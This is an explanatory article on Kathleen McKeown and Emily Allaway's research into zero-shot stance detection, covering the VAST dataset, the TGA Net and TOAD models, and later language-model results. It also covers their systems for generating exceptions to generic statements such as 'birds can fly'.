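# Kathleen McKeown and Emily Allaway on zero-shot stance detection and generics

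## Stance detection and the VAST dataset of 2020

Kathleen McKeown and Emily Allaway are computer scientists who work on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. McKeown holds the Henry and Gertrude Rothschild chair of computer science at Columbia University and, according to Columbia Engineering's profile *Kathleen McKeown*, has served as president of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Allaway wrote a doctoral thesis on implicit meaning in language with McKeown at Columbia and now teaches at the University of Edinburgh. They have published two connected lines of research, both on language in which much of the meaning is implicit. One is on stance detection, specifically whether a program can tell what position a text takes on a topic the program was not trained on. The other is on generics, which are generalizations without a word like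 "all" or "most". For example, people accept "birds can fly" as true although penguins cannot.

### Stance and sentiment

In stance detection, a program labels a text as pro, con or neutral on a given topic. The first example in Allaway and McKeown's *Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (2020) is a Fox News snippet about a criminal trial. Its writer expects the jury's verdict to ensure that "another violent criminal alien will be removed from our community". The snippet's stance on the topic "immigration" is con, although it never uses that word. The same text can have different labels for different topics.

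Stance differs from sentiment, which is the positive or negative tone of the wording. Allaway and McKeown counted sentiment words in their test data with a standard lexicon. Of the pro examples, 80% had more positive words than negative ones, but only 41% of the con examples had more negative words than positive ones. People often use positive words to oppose something. Sarcasm also makes stance differ from sentiment. One commenter who is pro on the topic "cyclists" writes "yes, let's hate cyclists" and concludes that cyclists are clearly the problem.

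### The link to slanted news and misinformation

The crime report shows why stance matters for the study of slanted news. A reader may absorb an article's position on immigration without noticing it, and a program that labels thousands of articles could show which way an outlet leans. *A Survey on Stance Detection for Mis- and Disinformation Identification* (Hardalov, Arora and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two uses of stance in identifying misinformation. Stance can serve as the fact-check itself, when the position of a piece of evidence towards a claim decides the verdict. More typically, it is one component among several, as when rumours are judged partly by the replies they attract. In the studies surveyed, posts that deny a rumour take time to appear, but their number then grows considerably if the rumour is false, so users' stances give some evidence of whether a rumour is true.

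In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) sorted 900 Reddit comments on three debunked claims into those that spread the claim, those that correct it and the rest. Comments that spread the claim were the hardest for programs to detect. People who correct a claim tend to cite evidence or contradict it openly, while those who believe it often express their belief implicitly or sarcastically.

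Allaway and McKeown's 2020 paper and its successor, *Adversarial Learning for Zero-Shot Stance Detection on Social Media* (Allaway, Srikanth and McKeown, 2021), mention hidden influences and slanted news as motives, but their experiments test only whether a program assigns the right stance label. A right label doesn't show whether a comment is true, since comments for or against a vaccine can rest on either accurate or invented figures. In their ethics statement, Allaway and colleagues describe a different use, which is helping officials learn how constituents feel about issues such as immigration policy. They also warn that someone could use the technology to pick out people as targets for disinformation.

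### Topic-specific, cross-target, zero-shot, few-shot

The traditional, topic-specific approach trains a separate classifier for each topic on many labelled examples. There are thousands of possible topics, and new ones appear whenever a new politician runs for office, so nobody can pay to label examples for them all. Cross-target stance detection avoids part of this cost by training a program on one topic, such as "legalization of abortion", and applying it to a related one, such as "feminist movement", with no labelled examples for the second. However, a person has to judge which topics are related, and that judgement may be wrong. When Allaway and colleagues compared the vocabulary of tweets on these subjects, tweets about the feminist movement were almost as close to those about Donald Trump as to those about the legalization of abortion.

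In zero-shot stance detection, a program is tested on topics that do not occur in its training data, and it is not told how they relate to the topics that do. In the few-shot setting, the training data includes very few examples on the test topic. In *Zero-shot stance detection*, a review of the field, Allaway and McKeown (2023) divide zero-shot tests into "many-topic" tests, which have a few examples on each of many unseen topics, and "few-topic" tests. The standard few-topic dataset, from the 2016 SemEval competition, has six topics with 564 to 984 tweets each, so success on it is weak evidence that a program would work on thousands of topics.

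"Zero-shot" has since acquired a second meaning. Lee and colleagues apply the term to large language models that receive instructions but no training on the task, which are better called prompted models. A zero-shot classifier in Allaway and McKeown's sense has been trained on thousands of stance labels, but none for the test topic. Scores for the two kinds of system therefore measure different things. Both kinds have had some exposure to the test topic, because the large amounts of ordinary text used to train language models include discussion of subjects such as gun control.

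### Tools and measures

Programs of this kind represent words or whole texts as embeddings, lists of numbers arranged so that expressions with similar uses have similar lists. BERT, a model that Google published in 2018, computes an embedding for each word that takes account of the words around it. It learned to do this by filling in hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on labelled examples of one task, adjusting its internal values to suit that task. In 2020 Allaway and McKeown instead kept BERT fixed and trained only the layers on top of it, which requires less computation.

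Human labels also need to be checked, usually by measuring annotator agreement, which is how often people give the same item the same label. Krippendorff's alpha adjusts this measure for agreement that would occur by chance. It equals 1 − D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>, where D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

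For the programs the main measure is macro-F1. Precision is the share of a program's uses of a label that are right. Recall is the share of the items with that label that it finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program labels 100 comments:

| Label | True cases | Times predicted | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
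|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pro | 40 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| con | 40 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| neutral | 20 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The program classifies 64 comments correctly, but its macro-F1 is (0.67 + 0.70 + 0.40)/3 = 0.59, because the low score on neutral counts for a third of the average although only a fifth of the comments are neutral. Much of the work on the SemEval tweets, including the 2021 paper, averages over pro and con only. The program would score 0.68 on that measure, so scores on the two datasets are not directly comparable.

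### How Allaway and McKeown built VAST

VAST stands for VAried Stance Topics. Its texts are reader comments from "Room for Debate", a section of *The New York Times*, taken from an earlier research corpus. That corpus recorded each commenter's position as a full statement, such as "Immigration is really a problem". Allaway and McKeown wanted short topics instead, so they first used a rule-based program that parsed each statement and extracted noun phrases that were the subject or object of the main verb. If it found none, it used the newspaper's categories for the article, excluding proper nouns. This produced 304 different topics from 3,365 comments, but some were useless. For example, the program extracted both "immigration" and "a problem" from the statement on immigration.

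Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then supplied the labels. Each worker read a comment and listed related topics before seeing the extracted topic. The worker then either rated the comment's stance on that topic on a five-point scale or replaced the topic with a better one. The researchers reduced the scale to pro, con and neutral. Three workers judged each pair of comment and topic, and the majority vote determined the label. The researchers removed 183 of the 696 workers for poor-quality work.

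A comment on tipping illustrates the procedure. The recorded position, "Not to tip", yielded no usable noun phrase, so the program took "workplace" from the article's categories instead. The commenter asks why customers should help out the owners of restaurants and bars, and suggests that the staff should have a living wage. The comment is pro on "living wage", which a worker substituted for "workplace", and con on "restaurant owners", which a worker had listed. Both labels are correct, so a program that ignores the topic must get one of them wrong.

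The listed topics make up the largest part of the data. Nobody labelled them separately. Allaway and McKeown gave each of them the stance that the worker had chosen for the main topic, on the observation that it generally applies there too. With these included, the dataset has 23,525 examples on 5,634 topics:

| Kind of example | Number |
|---|---|
| Extracted topic | 4,416 |
| Topic corrected by a worker | 3,594 |
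| Topic listed by a worker | 11,531 |
| Constructed neutral example | 3,984 |

The topics have a median of one example each and a mean of 2.4, and many are variants of each other, such as "guns on campus" and "firearms on campus". The older datasets used the same fixed phrase for every text on a subject.

### How new the unseen topics are

Allaway and McKeown randomly assigned whole comments to the training, development and test data, so no comment appears in more than one part. They kept listed topics only in the training data, so the three parts total 18,545 examples rather than 23,525. The test data has 3,006 examples. Of its 759 topics, 600 (79%) do not occur in the training data.

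An unseen topic here is a phrase that does not appear in the training data. The researchers compared the embeddings of the phrases to find out how many test topics reword a training topic, as "taxation policy" rewords "tax policy". At a threshold they set by inspecting a sample, 96 of the 600 topics, or 16%, closely resembled a training topic. The test is therefore not made up mainly of paraphrases, but the remaining 84% are not necessarily new subjects. When Allaway and McKeown grouped the training examples for their own model, TGA Net, the test topic "oil drilling" fell into the same group as "offshore drilling". The random assignment also does not keep comments from one debate together, so a program may well have trained on other readers' answers to the same question.

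Later results give some reason for suspicion here, because several models score higher on the unseen topics than on the few-shot ones, which should be easier. Motyka and Piasecki (2024), in *Target-phrase Zero-shot Stance Detection*, the main published criticism of VAST, take a similar pattern as a sign that the field needs a dataset with more distant test topics. *TATA* (2023), which presents another stance model, suggests instead that workers' conflicting labels in the training data may mislead the models on the topics they have seen. Both explanations could be true, and nobody seems to have separated their effects.

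The practical advice in Allaway and McKeown's 2023 review also mainly concerns this kind of overlap. They extend "zero-shot" from new topics to new languages, genres and sets of labels. They ask researchers to state which of these is meant to be new, control for overlap in it, use development data that are new in the same respect, and test every combination separately. They note that some work called "zero-shot" fails this standard, for instance because both the training and test data include Twitter data. The advice does not cover label quality, where VAST is weaker.

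### Problems with the labels

Workers agreed on 75% of the labels, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.427. Alpha is lower because it corrects for chance agreement. Nearly all the workers' labels are pro or con, in about equal numbers, so two people who guessed would agree about half the time, and 75% is only about halfway between that and perfect agreement. Other datasets have higher reported agreement. *Mawqif-XT* (2026), on Arabic tweets, reports 0.564 for stance, and *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (2025) reports 0.83, though with a different coefficient and on different material, so the ranking is only tentative.

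The extracted topics are part of the problem. Workers corrected the topic only 30% of the time and otherwise tended to choose a stance even when the topic made no sense or was far too general, like "everyone". Allaway and McKeown name such topics as the most common cause of disagreement. Motyka and Piasecki found "healthier" and "a smart investment" among the topics. Corrected topics are usually more sensible, but few workers made the same correction, so most labels for these topics presumably rest on one person's judgement. The agreement figures exclude corrected topics, although the test data includes them.

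The stance borrowed for a listed topic can also be wrong. In one example, a commenter defends public schools and argues that home schoolers do not deserve a tax break. The label for "home schoolers" is correctly con, but "public schools", which a worker had listed, was also labeled con. Allaway and McKeown give this example themselves and regard such errors as tolerable noise. Motyka and Piasecki left out the listed topics, which cut the training data from 13,477 examples to about 6,900. A BERT model then did slightly better, with a macro-F1 of 0.733 instead of 0.717, so it evidently did not need the omitted examples.

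The neutral label has a more serious problem. The original corpus had no neutral positions, and the workers produced only 350 neutral labels, so Allaway and McKeown constructed most of the neutral examples. They took the comments from about half of the extracted and corrected examples and paired each with a random topic from elsewhere in the data that shared no words with any topic given for that comment. A comment against declawing cats was thus labeled neutral on "attack", and one on marijuana and prescription drugs was labeled neutral on "israel". These labels are correct in a sense, since the commenters take no position on those topics. But a program can get them right without judging a position, by detecting that the text and topic are unrelated, and this may be all it learns to do for the neutral label.

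In an earlier stance detection task, the Fake News Challenge of 2017, programs compared a headline with an article. Hardalov and colleagues report that the models recognized unrelated articles almost perfectly, with an F1 above 0.99, but that the early ones reached at most 0.18 on articles that disagreed with the headline. The early models did poorly partly because examples of disagreement were scarce and partly because they relied on words that the headline and article shared.

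In VAST itself, Motyka and Piasecki found 114 neutral training examples and 45 neutral test examples in which the comment does concern the topic. On these 45, a model trained on the full data had an F1 of 0.081, and one trained without the constructed examples had 0.320. The difference comes almost entirely from precision (0.05 against 0.40). Recall was poor in both cases (0.22 and 0.27), which suggests that the shortage of real neutral examples contributes at least as much as harm from the constructed ones. Motyka and Piasecki acknowledge that the figures are rough because there are only 45 test cases.

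This gap is a problem for slanted news, where the important comparison is between a report that argues against immigration and one that covers it evenly. The even report is on topic but neutral, and VAST has very few examples of that kind. Some later datasets separate neutral texts from irrelevant ones. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection* (2026) introduces one with "irrelevant" as a fourth label. Its irrelevant examples also come from recombining texts and topics, but human annotators assigned the neutral label, including to texts that criticize or endorse both sides.

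## Models for unseen topics, from 2020 to 2026

Allaway and McKeown published VAST together with their model, TGA Net (Topic-Grouped Attention Net). The model is based on the idea that a topic missing from the training data usually resembles some topics in it. For instance, comments about "drug addicts" have something in common with comments about cannabis and gateway drugs, and a model might use this similarity without a person pointing it out.

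### How TGA Net works

TGA Net first passes the comment and the topic through BERT together, as a sentence pair. Each word's embedding then reflects both texts, so the words of the same comment have different embeddings when the topic is "living wage" than when it is "restaurant owners".

The model next finds which training examples the new one resembles. BERT encodes the comment and the topic separately. Allaway and McKeown average the embeddings of the comment's words, giving less weight to words that are common everywhere. They average the topic's words evenly and join the two averages into one vector. They grouped the vectors for all the training data with Ward's method, which merges groups step by step while keeping the squared distances within each group small. They tried 20 random values between 50 and 300 for the number of clusters and chose 197, which gave a median cluster size of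 62 examples. For a new example, the model picks the nearest cluster and uses its centre as a "generalized topic representation". It assigns the unseen topic "free college education" to a cluster with "public school system", "education tax" and "homeschool tax credit".

The centre then determines how much each word of the topic counts:

s<sub>i</sub> = softmax<sub>i</sub>( t<sub>i</sub> · (W r) / √E )

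c = Σ<sub>i</sub> s<sub>i</sub> t<sub>i</sub>

Here r is the centre, t<sub>i</sub> is the embedding of the topic's i-th word from the joint encoding, and E is the number of dimensions in that embedding. The matrix W, learned in training, converts r to the same number of dimensions. The dot product is large when a word's embedding points in the same direction as the converted centre. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and c is the weighted average of the topic's word embeddings. A two-layer network takes c and the average of the comment's embeddings as input and outputs a probability for each of pro, con and neutral.

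The cluster therefore affects the classifier only through the weights on the topic's own words. If a topic is a single token, this formula gives it a weight of 1 in every cluster, so the clustering has no effect. This may be one reason the gains are small.

On the unseen topics, TGA Net had a macro-F1 of 0.666. BERT with joint encoding and no clusters had 0.661, and BERT with separate encoding of comment and topic had 0.454, so joint encoding accounted for most of TGA Net's lead over separate encoding. Over all topics, Allaway and McKeown found no statistically significant difference between TGA Net and joint BERT, except that TGA Net did better on pro examples, specifically those on few-shot topics.

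Allaway and McKeown list F1 for pro and con only, but the neutral score can be calculated from the average. On unseen topics, switching from separate to joint encoding raises F1 from about 0.44 to about 0.85 for neutral, from 0.414 to 0.546 for pro, and from 0.506 to 0.584 for con. Two-thirds of the gain therefore comes from the neutral label, where VAST mostly tests whether the comment and the topic are related. BERT's pretraining included a similar task, predicting whether one sentence follows another.

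### Sarcasm, quotations and sentiment words

The clusters helped more on some difficult comments. TGA Net's accuracy was 0.637 on sarcastic comments, against 0.587 for joint BERT, and 0.661 on comments with quotations, against 0.625. Quotations are hard because commenters often quote the opposing side. The clusters hardly helped (0.547 against 0.541) on comments that are pro on one topic and con on another, where a model has to attend to the topic.

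Allaway and McKeown also conclude that TGA Net relies less on sentiment words. To test this, they replaced such words with near-synonyms of the opposite tone until a mostly positive comment was mostly negative, or the reverse. A model that ignores sentiment should score about the same before and after. TGA Net was steadier in the two tests that added positive words, where its F1 changed by 0.01 each time, while joint BERT's changed by 0.03 and 0.04. When the swaps made con comments more negative, both models gained 0.04. When they made pro comments more negative, TGA Net's F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.67, while joint BERT's fell only from 0.71 to 0.69. The conclusion therefore holds only for positive words. The swaps are also rough, and one turned "something terrible" into "something tremendous", which changes the commenter's meaning as well as the tone.

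### TOAD and the hidden topic

The SemEval tweets cover only six topics, so there is little variety to cluster. For this setting, Allaway and colleagues built TOAD (Topic-Adversarial Network), which treats each topic as a domain, or separate kind of data. A classifier trained on a handful of topics can easily pick up cues that work only for those topics. TOAD is meant to remove such cues by training two networks against each other.

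A BiLSTM, a network that reads text word by word in both directions, encodes the topic, and a second BiLSTM encodes the tweet, taking the topic into account. An attention layer condenses the result into one vector, and a linear transformation adjusts it. A stance classifier uses the adjusted vector to predict pro, con or neutral, and a topic discriminator uses the same vector to predict the tweet's topic. The aim is a vector that lets the classifier predict the stance but keeps the discriminator from predicting the topic. Because stance depends on the topic, the classifier also receives the topic's encoding directly. Without that connection, the score fell by 10.2 points on Donald Trump and 7.8 on Hillary Clinton.

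Training minimizes a single loss:

L = λ<sub>rec</sub>(L<sub>text</sub> + L<sub>phrase</sub>) + λ<sub>tr</sub>L<sub>tr</sub> + L<sub>stance</sub> − ρL<sub>topic</sub>

- L<sub>stance</sub> is the classifier's error on labelled tweets. It is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability.
- L<sub>topic</sub> is the discriminator's error. The minus sign means that the shared encoding improves, by this measure, when the discriminator does worse. The factor ρ is zero for the first 50 passes through the data and then grows, so the model learns some stance detection before the contest begins.
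- L<sub>text</sub> and L<sub>phrase</sub> measure how badly a further layer reconstructs the encodings of the tweet and of the topic phrase. They stop the model from defeating the discriminator by simply destroying information.
- L<sub>tr</sub> measures how far the linear transformation departs from one that changes nothing. It keeps the adjustments small.

The λs are fixed weights. If the whole model were trained to minimize this loss, the discriminator would learn to predict the topic badly. Gradient reversal avoids this by training the discriminator normally, to identify the topic as accurately as it can, but flipping the sign of its gradient before it reaches the shared layers. Those layers then change in the direction that makes the topic harder to identify.

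Allaway and colleagues trained TOAD on five topics and tested it on the sixth, holding out each topic in turn. Scores are the average F1 on pro and con, in percent. The last column shows homogeneity, a measure of how closely the encodings cluster by topic, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1.

| Test topic | BERT | TOAD | TOAD without discriminator | TOAD without unlabelled tweets | Homogeneity with / without discriminator |
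|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 40.1 | 49.5 | 41.5 | 40.0 | 0.034 / 0.102 |
| Hillary Clinton | 49.6 | 51.2 | 49.3 | 51.1 | 0.118 / 0.135 |
| Feminist movement | 41.9 | 54.1 | 43.0 | 44.0 | 0.293 / 0.078 |
| Legalization of abortion | 44.8 | 46.2 | 39.2 | 46.2 | 0.091 / 0.075 |
| Atheism | 55.2 | 46.1 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 0.091 / 0.033 |
| Climate change is a real concern | 37.3 | 30.9 | 29.7 | 26.1 | 0.144 / 0.097 |

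TOAD was significantly better than BERT on Trump and the feminist movement, and significantly worse on atheism. The other three differences were not significant. The climate scores mean little, since only about 26 of the 564 tweets are con. TOAD has about 600,000 adjustable values, roughly 0.5% of BERT's 110 million, and can train on an ordinary processor. But it took longer to run, averaging 20 minutes compared with 15 for BERT, according to the appendix.

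The comparison may also overstate TOAD's advantage. On held-out tweets about the training topics, BERT scored only 42 to 45, while a plain BiLSTM model scored 61 to 69, so BERT was evidently doing badly even on familiar topics. Allaway and colleagues tried 20 combinations of settings for TOAD but used fixed settings for BERT, so a better-tuned BERT might have matched TOAD.

### What TOAD knows about the test topic

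TOAD's test topics are not entirely new to the model, because Allaway and colleagues trained its discriminator with about 2,000 unlabelled tweets on each one. They selected these tweets from an existing collection by keyword, such as "femini" or "climate". This is standard in work on domain adaptation, and the tweets came from outside the test data, but BERT was trained without them. Without these tweets, TOAD scored 40.0 on Trump, level with BERT, and its lead on the feminist movement shrank from 12.2 points to 2.1. Using TOAD on a new topic requires gathering tweets about it and retraining the model.

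The explanation for its success is also in doubt. Allaway and colleagues argue that TOAD does better because its encodings carry less information about the topic, and that the discriminator helps little when it doesn't reduce that information. They support this by comparing Trump with Clinton, and the figures for those two topics fit. But on the other four topics, reported in the appendix, the encodings were more closely tied to topic with the discriminator than without it. The feminist movement fits the explanation worst. Homogeneity, which measures this tie, almost quadrupled there, yet the discriminator improved the stance score by 11.1 points, more than on any other topic. Training against the discriminator helped on all six topics, but apparently not, or not only, by hiding the topic.

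### Political targeting, employers and dialect

Besides the warning about disinformation, Allaway and colleagues mention political advertising and employers who want to identify their employees' political opinions in TOAD's ethics statement. They point out that they could not do this themselves, because their data contains nothing that identifies users, and that such uses would violate Twitter's terms for developers. Neither safeguard would hinder an employer who already has posts with names attached, since a stance classifier needs only the text.

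They also did not know whether the tweets fairly represented African American Vernacular English, so they could not say whether the tool would treat its speakers fairly. They considered the technology too inaccurate to deploy. That was clearly right when scores were around 50, but scores have since risen considerably.

### Scores in 2026

On the six Twitter topics, newer models have surpassed those of 2020 and 2021. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who introduced the tweet dataset with "irrelevant" as a fourth label, also tested prompted DeepSeek-V4 on these topics. It scored 83.91 overall, with 83.27 on Trump and 82.73 on the feminist movement. Their system, KIRP, combines a language model's reasoning with a knowledge graph and a trained classifier. It scored 84.05, only 0.14 higher. The tweets and their labels have been public since 2016, so recent models may have been trained on them.

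In September 2026, Li, Ning and colleagues published the most useful comparison for VAST, *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* They ran several prompted models on all 3,006 test examples, with reasoning switched off in the general-purpose language models. They also tested Jev, a specialized model that only chooses among given options, and fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on VAST's training data. Their figures cover seen and unseen topics together, so they should be compared with TGA Net's score on all topics, 66.5, rather than its zero-shot score.

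| System | Pro | Con | Neutral | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGA Net (2020) | 57.3 | 59.0 | about 83 | 66.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 70.26 | 75.35 | 77.91 | 74.51 |
| Jev, prompted | 72.71 | 77.13 | 83.92 | 77.92 |
| GPT-5.6, prompted | 73.95 | 78.25 | 82.05 | 78.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | – | – | – | 79.91 |

GPT-5.6 beats TGA Net by almost 12 points, and all of that gain is on pro and con examples. Performance on neutral examples has not improved in six years, which is less surprising given that most neutral examples in VAST are random pairings that a 2020 model could already recognize.

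The fine-tuned model scored highest despite having only 7 billion parameters and dating from 2024, but that result comes from a single run. Part of its advantage may come from learning how VAST's workers tend to label. Li and colleagues also tested the systems on Chinese conversations in which all the test topics were new. GPT-5.6 scored 73.62 on these conversations, while Qwen2.5-7B scored only 60.85 after fine-tuning on that dataset.

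### Combining language models with training

Several recent methods use a language model to prepare the text and a smaller trained network to assign the label. In *Induce, Align, Predict*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) have the language model write out the reasoning behind a stance in logical form and then generalize it into reusable patterns. For example, "increases health risks" and "reduces economic stability" are both cases of a bad consequence, which counts against the topic. A trained network compares the reasoning in a new text with these patterns. On VAST's unseen topics, the method scored 80.9 with GPT-3.5 and 82.8 with GPT-4o, compared with 65.1 and 80.0 when the models were prompted directly. The patterns and training added almost 16 points to the weaker model but under 3 to the stronger, and it's an open question whether they would add anything to a 2026 model.

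In *Towards Transparent Stance Detection*, Upadhyaya, Nejdl and Fisichella (2025) reached the highest VAST score among these methods, 85.56, also on unseen topics, with half the training data. Their system, IRIS, uses Llama 3.1 to extract every snippet of the comment that could support some stance. A ranking model compares each snippet with three collections of posts, one for each label. A classifier then predicts a stance from each of the most relevant snippets and a short description of the comment's tone, and the system takes the majority prediction. Readers can also see which snippets the decision was based on. With a tenth of the training data, IRIS still scored 78.68. These fractions somewhat understate how much labelled data IRIS uses, because the three collections come from existing stance datasets and the posts were sorted by their labels, although the ranking model isn't given the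 labels themselves.

An alternative is to give the model background text on the topic. In *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?* (2025), Nguyen and Kim found that Wikipedia excerpts and web search results tend to make language models worse at stance detection. The models' answers often matched the stance or tone of the added text rather than that of the text they were classifying.

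### What may hold the scores down

Most of these scores lie between 74 and 83, and nobody has established why they don't go higher. The labels may be one reason. VAST's workers often disagreed with each other, so even a perfect reader would lose points for departing from the majority. The Twitter data has a similar weakness. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) describes a tweet labeled "against" on the legalization of abortion, in which three new annotators found no reference to abortion. A language model that saw only this tweet sensibly answered "none", which counted as an error. The annotators could confirm the label only after reading other tweets by the same person.

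The prompt may matter too. Li and colleagues told the models to choose neutral when a text is too ambiguous, whereas VAST's workers usually picked a side even when the topic made little sense. A model that follows the instruction will miss some of those labels. GPT-5.6 also had to label up to 100 comments in one request, and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 25. On the Twitter topics, GPT-3.5 scored 72.07 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 79.89 with a prompt that made it consider alternative stances before choosing. The same change raised DeepSeek-V4 from 81.74 to 83.91.

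It is unclear whether turning on a model's reasoning would improve stance detection. *PerSo* (2026), which tests how well models understand people in persuasive conversations, compared versions of Qwen-3.5 with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the largest version's accuracy on emotions from 41.0% to 48.75%, but it lowered a mid-sized version's accuracy on intentions from 73.75% to 66.5%. It seemed to help most where the text was least explicit. If that carries over to stance, reasoning would help most with sarcastic and indirect comments, but Li and colleagues did not test this. The IRIS result suggests that the labels alone don't limit scores to 80, although a system trained on VAST can also learn to reproduce the dataset's quirks.

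### Stereotypes in stance judgements

An average score can also hide errors that affect particular groups of writers. In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) examined dialect, which the TOAD paper had left as an open question, and the complexity of the writing, which they measured with a standard formula based on sentence and word length. Among texts with the same true stance, they compared how often a model recognized that stance for one group of writers and for the rest.

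The complexity of a post's language made a clear difference on some topics. Most of the models were less likely to detect opposition to marijuana in simply worded posts, and for Mistral the gap reached about 40 percentage points. Most also tended to classify complex posts as favourable to Barack Obama, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 tended to classify them as opposed to gay rights. Complexity had little effect on the results for abortion. The marijuana result is based on a small sample, about 180 posts against marijuana across four levels of difficulty.

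The results on dialect are much weaker than the abstract's claim that models wrongly associate African American English with opposition to Donald Trump. Dubreuil and colleagues themselves describe very little bias, and the association appears in one model, FLAN-T5, at a low level. They had 339 tweets that a program had identified as African American English, so they could have missed a moderate bias. All five models are also small or old by now. The study gives good reason to run the same check on current models before anyone uses them to measure what different groups think, but its results can't show what that check would find.

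### Finding the topics as well

Every test so far gives the system a topic. People who study slanted news often don't know the topic in advance, because the interesting cases are articles about one subject, such as crime, that take a position on another, such as immigration. In *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that the system find the topics itself, however many there are, and give the stance on each. They built a dataset of 70,931 posts from the Chinese platform Weibo for this purpose.

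Scoring is harder here because "gun control" and "firearms laws" should both count as correct. Their measure for topics combines similarity in meaning and wording with a check on whether the system found enough topics. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored highest, with 66.99 out of 100. Another fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model had the best F1 for stance, 79.26, but this counts only posts for which the system had found the topics well enough. GPT-4o with instructions alone scored 54.09 on topics and 74.45 on stance.

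These figures are probably somewhat high. Three language models wrote the first labels, and a post stayed in the dataset only if at least two agreed on both its topic and its stance. Eight people then checked the results and removed unclear posts. The remaining posts are likely to be easier to classify than Weibo posts in general. The best topic finder was also built on Qwen2.5-7B, one of the three labeling models.

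## Generating exceptions to generics, 2022 to 2024

The second line of research addresses a practical problem with generics. A program that stores "birds can fly" and "penguins are birds" as facts will infer that penguins can fly. Allaway, McKeown and others built two systems that automatically generate the missing exceptions, the second partly to correct the first.

### What makes a generic true

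A generic doesn't indicate how many members of a kind it covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* points out that "all ravens" or "most ravens" can answer the question "how many ravens are black?", but "ravens are black" can't. An instantiation is a case in which the generic holds, and an exception is a case that runs counter to the generic without making it false. For the generic "birds can fly", "owls can fly" is an instantiation and "penguins can't fly" is an exception.

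No fixed proportion of a kind's members determines whether a generic about that kind is true. This is a problem for the view that a generic is true when enough members have the property, which Cohen (2022), in *Genericity*, calls inductivist and describes as one of two general approaches. People accept "ducks lay eggs" and reject "ducks are female", although only female ducks lay eggs. They accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", which is true of about 1% of ticks, and reject "humans are right-handed", which is true of over 90% of humans. Adding a silent "usually" to generics doesn't solve the problem, since "books are usually paperbacks" is true and "books are paperbacks" is false.

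Comparing kinds works better, but it also fails in some cases. Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024), in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, discuss "mosquitoes carry malaria". Few mosquitoes do, but a mosquito is more likely to carry malaria than a randomly chosen insect, which could explain why the sentence sounds true. By the same reasoning, "bees are sterile" should sound true, because most bees in a colony are sterile workers and most other insects are not, but people reject it. Later theories add a causal link between the kind and the property and get more cases right.

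The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, a co-author of the 2024 article, argues that generics express the mind's default way of generalizing. Children learn them before they learn words like "all". Leslie also argues that people accept generics about rare but dangerous properties, such as "sharks attack swimmers", because they assume that any shark would attack given the chance. Both systems start from existing collections of generics, so neither requires an account of what makes a generic true.

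### Why a program needs the exceptions

If all birds can fly and Polly is a bird, then Polly can fly, whatever else we learn about her. The generic "birds can fly" supports that conclusion only provisionally, and a person drops it on learning that Polly is a penguin. Logicians call this reasoning nonmonotonic because new information can remove conclusions as well as add them. To reason this way about Polly, a program needs to know that penguins can't fly, but databases of everyday knowledge such as ConceptNet contain many generics and rarely list their exceptions.

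*Penguins Don't Fly* (Allaway, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) presented the first method for generating both exceptions and instantiations of generics. McKeown and researchers at the Allen Institute for AI were co-authors, and the paper appeared at a conference in 2023. It provides the cases that nonmonotonic reasoning requires, but *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) notes that it does not test whether language models can reason with them.

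### Three categories and their logical forms

Allaway and colleagues divide a generic into a concept K ("birds"), a relation r ("can") and a property P ("fly"). They then assign it to one of three categories:

- In a quasi-definitional generic, the property is essential to the concept. "Stars produce radiation" has the form K(x) ∧ r(x,y) ⟹ P(y): if x is a star and produces y, then y is radiation.
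- In a principled generic, the property has a strong association with the concept, or is rare but striking. "Birds can fly" and "sharks attack swimmers" have the form K(x) ∧ P(y) ⟹ r(x,y): if x is a bird and y is flying, then x can do y.
- In a characterizing generic, such as "cars have radios", the connection is looser, though still no accident. It can take either form, depending on how one reads it.

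An exception to a generic is a case where its "if–then" form fails, meaning the first part is true and the second is false. For "birds can fly", this gives K(x) ∧ P(y) ∧ ¬r(x,y), a bird that can't fly. For "stars produce radiation", it gives a star that produces something other than radiation. Almost anything could fit that description, so the researchers require a relevant alternative, which rules out "stars produce movies". Their own example, "stars produce light", is a poor choice because light is a form of radiation, which makes the sentence an instantiation rather than an exception.

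Instantiations have the same form in every category, K(x) ∧ r(x,y) ∧ P(y). The researchers replaced the implication with "and" because an implication about birds is automatically true of anything that isn't a bird. Otherwise, airplanes would count as an instantiation of "birds can fly".

### "Birds can fly" in the 2022 system

The logical forms lead to seven templates. Each one fixes how a sentence begins and restricts how it may continue:

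| Purpose | Beginning | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Exception, quasi-definitional | "Stars produce" | an alternative to radiation |
| Exception, quasi-definitional | "Sun produces" | an alternative to radiation |
| Exception, principled | "Birds can't" | a type of flying, such as "soar" |
| Exception, principled | "Penguins can't" | "fly" |
| Instantiation | "Sparrows can" | "fly" |
| Instantiation | "Birds can" | a type of flying |
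| Instantiation | "Sparrows can" | a type of flying |

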